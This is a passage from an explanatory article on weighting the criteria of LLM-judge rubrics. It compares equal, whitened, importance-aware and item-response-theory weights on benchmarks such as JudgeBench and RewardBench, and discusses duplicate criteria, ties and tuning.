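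The labels also tend to apply to the response as a whole. New weights that make an honesty rubric better at predicting which response people prefer may simply favour the kinds of honesty people like.

### Splitting and filtering criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, propose recursive rubric decomposition, which writes a rubric for each prompt and then corrects its weights. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts a list of criteria. The software then repeats three steps:

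1. It finds every criterion that more than two of the sample responses meet and has the model break it into narrower ones.
2. It discards criteria that favour the output of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over that of a stronger one, GPT-4o.
3. It discards criteria that conflict with others or largely repeat them.

The loop stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one of the test sets, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

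The first step splits criteria that many responses meet, because these do little to tell responses apart. With equal weights, the concerns that models already handle well would therefore tend to gain the most points. Shen and colleagues warn that the second step can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or calibrated uncertainty, and they recommend switching it off or replacing it in those cases. In an honesty rubric, it could delete "The response says how certain its assessment is" just because the weak model hedges more.

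### A bound on wrong choices

To choose the weights, Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that a rubric picks the worse response. Each criterion has an edge, *μ*, which is 0 if it does no better than a coin toss and 1 if it always points to the better response. A criterion that is right 75% of the time has an edge of 0.5. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each criterion's errors vary and how far the errors of different criteria go together. If Σ is the same whichever response is better, the bound is

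$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w}\right)$$

where *w* is the list of weights. The numerator grows as the criteria become better at finding the better response. The denominator grows when their errors go together, because such errors don't cancel out.

The bound shows why adding correlated criteria soon stops helping. If all criteria have the same weight, edge and error variance, and the errors of any two correlate at *ρ*, then *m* criteria give the same bound as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 criteria are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above about 3.3.

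The bound is loose, so lowering it does not guarantee fewer errors. For a single criterion that is wrong 25% of the time, it gives a limit of about 85%.

If the edges were known, the best weights would be proportional to Σ<sup>−1</sup>*μ*. Estimating edges takes labelled pairs, which are usually unavailable for a new prompt. Shen and colleagues therefore use

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

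where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying by the inverse square root of a covariance matrix is called whitening. It turns correlated variables into uncorrelated ones with equal variance, which the formula then counts equally. The paper proves that these weights give the best result under the least favourable edges, provided that no edge is negative after whitening.

### Whitened weights on a small example

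In this example, the verdicts on three criteria have equal variance. The verdicts on correcting the market figure and naming the plan's weakness correlate at *ρ*, and those on stating certainty correlate with neither. The formula gives the first two criteria a weight of 1/√(1 + *ρ*) each and the third a weight of 1. At a correlation of 0.6, as in the 100 business-plan responses, the first two each have a weight of 0.79, or 30.6% of the points, and the third has 38.7%.

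| Correlation within the pair | Pair's share of points, whitened | Pair's effective weight, equal weights | Pair's effective weight, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.6 | 61.3% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 59.2% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Almost 1 | 58.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

If the two correlated criteria were near-copies, they should count as one criterion and together receive 50% of the points. Whitening lowers their share only to 58.6%. In this example, it removes the extra influence that comes from correlation, but the pair still accounts for two-thirds of the variance because it makes up two of the three criteria.

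More generally, *k* near-copies receive the combined weight of √*k* separate criteria. Four near-copies of one of the evaluator's four concerns would get 40% of the points, still well above the 25% she intended. Using Σ<sup>−1</sup> instead of Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> would give near-copies the combined weight of one criterion if all edges were equal. Neither formula works with exact copies, because the covariance matrix has no inverse.

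The same difficulty arises when there are few responses. A covariance matrix for 20 criteria estimated from eight responses has no inverse unless the evaluator adjusts it, for example by adding a small number to each variance.

### Correlation without duplication

Whitening also discounts distinct criteria that good responses tend to meet together. Suppose two criteria each identify the better response in 90% of pairs and make their errors independently. Both are right in 81% of pairs and both are wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. If each response in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, the two criteria's verdicts have a correlation of 0.64, although neither criterion repeats the other.

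The bound does not penalise criteria that agree because they both track quality, since its Σ covers only the criteria's errors. However, Shen and colleagues estimate the covariances for the weights from unlabelled scores, which cannot show whether criteria agree because they track quality or because they repeat each other.

A third criterion that is right only 55% of the time, again with independent errors, would barely correlate with the other two. Whitening would therefore give it the largest weight, 38.6%, and give the two good criteria 30.7% each. The weights that minimise the bound would give the third criterion about 2%. The method may do better in practice, because useful criteria can also differ in how much they correlate, but the example shows that a low correlation is a poor guide to a criterion's value.

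### Equal, model-assigned and whitened weights

Shen and colleagues compared three sets of weights for the rubrics their loop produced. They tested them on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding and are labelled by correctness. They also used about 10,200 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses.

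| Judge | Test set | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

With GPT-4o, the gain from whitening is about 12 pairs on JudgeBench and 255 on PPE. If the pairs are independent, the PPE gain is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Whether chance could explain the JudgeBench gain depends on how many outcomes the new weights changed. A net gain of 12 pairs would be fairly convincing if 30 outcomes changed, but not if 60 did.

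The comparison with equal weights may overstate the importance of whitening. Weights from a language model, which do not use the measured correlations, achieve more than half of the gain over equal weights in every row. Ties may also contribute to the gain, because two responses that meet the same number of criteria tie under equal weights but usually not under whitened weights. The method prefers a response only if its score is strictly higher. If the evaluation counted ties as errors, breaking ties at random in 6% of pairs would alone raise accuracy by 3 percentage points.

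Whitened weights still outperformed equal weights when Shen and colleagues varied the stopping rule on JudgeBench. Equal weights scored between 66.3% and 70.0%, and whitened weights between 71.4% and 73.3%. The gap was largest, at 6.8 points, when the loop ran longest, stopping after 20 rejections. This fits the idea that long lists accumulate correlated criteria, though all these results come from the same 350 pairs.

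*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whitening on its own, with the criteria and verdicts held fixed. The baseline used importance scores from 1 to 5, assigned by a language model, rather than equal weights. Whitening lowered accuracy from 73.20% to 72.20% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and raised it from 73.00% to 73.27% with Llama 3.1 405B. The comparable gains over model-assigned weights in the earlier study were only 0.9 to 1.3 points. It is therefore still unclear whether whitening improves on a language model's weights.

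Qian and colleagues also combined the verdicts along a hierarchy of criteria, which resembles giving each group of criteria its own share. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points with one judge and 1.7 with the other. This is a reason to doubt that group shares would predict preferences better. It isn't evidence against using them to give each concern the share its author intended, because the labels contain no information about the author's intentions.

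### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Yang and colleagues, whose example about the capital of France showed how minor criteria can outweigh a correct answer, derive weights from importance instead of correlation. They give GPT-4.1 the prompt, the full rubric and two of its criteria, and ask which of the two, if either, should carry more weight. They ask about each pair twice, once in each order, so a rubric with 20 criteria needs 380 questions.

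If both answers name the same criterion, the software records that it should have *α* times the weight of the other. Otherwise it records a ratio of 1. These ratios form a matrix **A**, and the weights solve

$$\mathbf{A}w = \lambda_{\max}w$$

where *λ*<sub>max</sub> is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This makes *w* the principal eigenvector, the list of weights that best fits the ratios in this sense. For example, if one criterion beats three others, those three tie, and *α* is 3, the weights are in the ratio 3:1:1:1. The important criterion gets 50% of the points and each of the others 16.7%.

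The model's answers may contradict one another. It might rank certainty above accuracy, accuracy above tone, and tone above certainty. To detect such cases, Yang and colleagues use a consistency index that the mathematician Thomas Saaty proposed in 1977:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1}$$

Here *K* is the number of criteria. The index is 0 when the weights reproduce every ratio exactly. With *α* = 3, the circular ranking has an index of 0.67, and all three criteria get equal weights. Even a clear ranking of three criteria has an index of 0.07, because the fixed ratio makes the top criterion three times as important as the bottom one, but the two steps of three between them imply nine times.

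The software divides the index by its average for random matrices of the same size. If the result exceeds a threshold, *τ*, GPT-4.1 answers all the questions again, this time with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The new answers replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

### Three weightings on six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues compared their weights with equal and whitened weights on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method. They gave half credit for ties, so breaking ties at random would not raise a method's score on average.

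| Benchmark | Equal weights | Whitened weights | Importance-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

Whitening improved accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points over equal weights, and importance-aware weighting added another 0.2 to 1.8. On average, the importance-aware weights were 2.6 points ahead of equal weights and 1.0 ahead of whitened ones.

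Some of that last point may come from tuning. Yang and colleagues chose *α* and *τ* separately for each benchmark, and they do not describe using separate data to choose them. The exact value of *α* seems to matter little, since every tested value of 2 or more beat whitening on average over four of the benchmarks. But the lead is only 0.2 points on ResearchQA and 0.3 on Chat-Hard, so a favourable choice of settings could account for it.

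Accuracy on JudgeBench also dropped, from 78.3% to 75.8%, when GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in a single query instead of one pair at a time. That is slightly below the 76.2% for equal weights. The drop suggests that language models have difficulty judging a whole list at once, but this comparison doesn't test whether they show the splitting bias found in people.

The choice of judge affected accuracy much more than the weights did. With equal weights on JudgeBench, accuracy was 58.9% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 80.2% with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Importance-aware weights raised these figures by 1.8 and 2.8 points.

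### Copies of an important criterion

Overlap is one of the problems Yang and colleagues set out to solve. In their example, one response to a question about longer opening hours explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. But a less informative response scores higher under equal weights because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Comparing the importance of criteria does not by itself prevent double counting. Yang and colleagues prove that criteria judged equally important receive equal weights, as long as the model's judgements contain no contradictions. If the model treats every copy of an important criterion as important, each copy gets the same high weight.

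The table shows how one concern's share grows as near-copies of it are added to a list with three unrelated criteria. For the importance-aware weights, *α* is 3, and every copy ranks above each of the three unrelated criteria in importance.

| Criteria for the concern | Equal weights | Whitened weights | Importance-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
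| 3 | 50.0% | 36.6% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

If each group had a fixed share, every column would stay at its first value. Whitening slows the growth of a group's share, while importance-aware weighting starts from a higher share, which still grows.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 may change this, because they rank a duplicate below a specific, unique requirement. They do not specify which of two copies is the duplicate. Suppose the list has two copies of the important criterion and the same three minor ones. If the model ranks one copy above the minor criteria and the other below them, the concern gets 49% of the points, close to the 50% it had before. If the model treats both copies as duplicates and ranks them below the minor criteria, the concern's share falls to 18%.

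Yang and colleagues did not add copies to their rubrics to see which of these outcomes occurs. An evaluator could easily test this by adding a paraphrase of one criterion, recalculating the weights and checking whether the total for that concern has changed.

### Agreement between two halves of a rubric

An evaluator can also test a rubric's reliability without preference labels by dividing the criteria at random into two halves, ranking the same responses with each half, and measuring how well the rankings agree. If the ranking depends heavily on which criteria are in a half, a different author's list might well have produced a different ranking.

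Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use this test on a scoring method borrowed from educational testing. Item response theory treats a set of answers as evidence about one underlying ability. Here the answers are the verdicts, and the ability is the quality of a response, *z*. The probability that a response meets criterion *j* is

$$P(v_j = 1) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

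where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty, *b<sub>j</sub>*, is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, *a<sub>j</sub>*, determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. A neural network predicts both values from the prompt and the text of the criterion. The software then finds the quality that best explains all the verdicts, combined with a prior assumption that qualities follow a normal distribution around zero.

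If two criteria discriminate equally well, meeting the harder one raises the estimate more. Two responses that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different scores. With all discriminations set to 1, the method separated 83.3% of such pairs on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset.

Yazdani and colleagues measured agreement between the halves with Kendall's *τ*, a rank correlation unrelated to the threshold *τ* above. Without ties, it is the share of response pairs that both halves rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They compared their method with ordinary points on this measure, which they expressed in percentage points.

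| Dataset | Gain in agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| RaR Science | 15.1 points |
| Medical, Science and RubricBench | 0.5 to 3.6 points |

If there were no ties, the gain on RaR Science would mean that the halves agreed on about 7.5% more of the pairs. Rubrics whose halves had agreed least under ordinary points gained the most. The gain was 14 points in the lowest fifth and 1 point in the highest. Some of this pattern is expected, because some rubrics were in the lowest fifth partly by chance.

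Overlapping criteria can raise the agreement between two halves of a list without improving the score. If all ten criteria were paraphrases of "The response corrects the wrong market figure", any two halves would rank the responses identically, but the list would cover only one of four concerns. Replacing the duplicates with criteria for the missing concerns could improve the rubric and still lower the agreement.

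The item-response method does not correct for duplicates either. It assumes that the verdicts are independent once the quality of a response is known, so each copy counts as new evidence. In a simpler version that uses a logistic curve, responses rank by the total discrimination of the criteria they meet, so three equally discriminating copies of a criterion count three times as much as one.

Yazdani and colleagues checked this assumption by measuring how much of the dependence between pairs of verdicts the estimated quality could explain, and found that it explained 72.8% to 85.3%. The share of pairs that still showed redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the rate expected by chance among pairs with the most similar wording, and within 0.7 points of that rate among the least similar.

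This analysis begins to separate the two kinds of correlation that whitening treats alike. Criteria that agree because good responses meet both should show little dependence after the software accounts for quality, while duplicates should remain dependent. Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling this remaining dependence, and a weighting method could discount only that. Rubrics with trade-offs, such as detail against brevity, would still need care because the current model assumes that a better response is more likely to meet every criterion.
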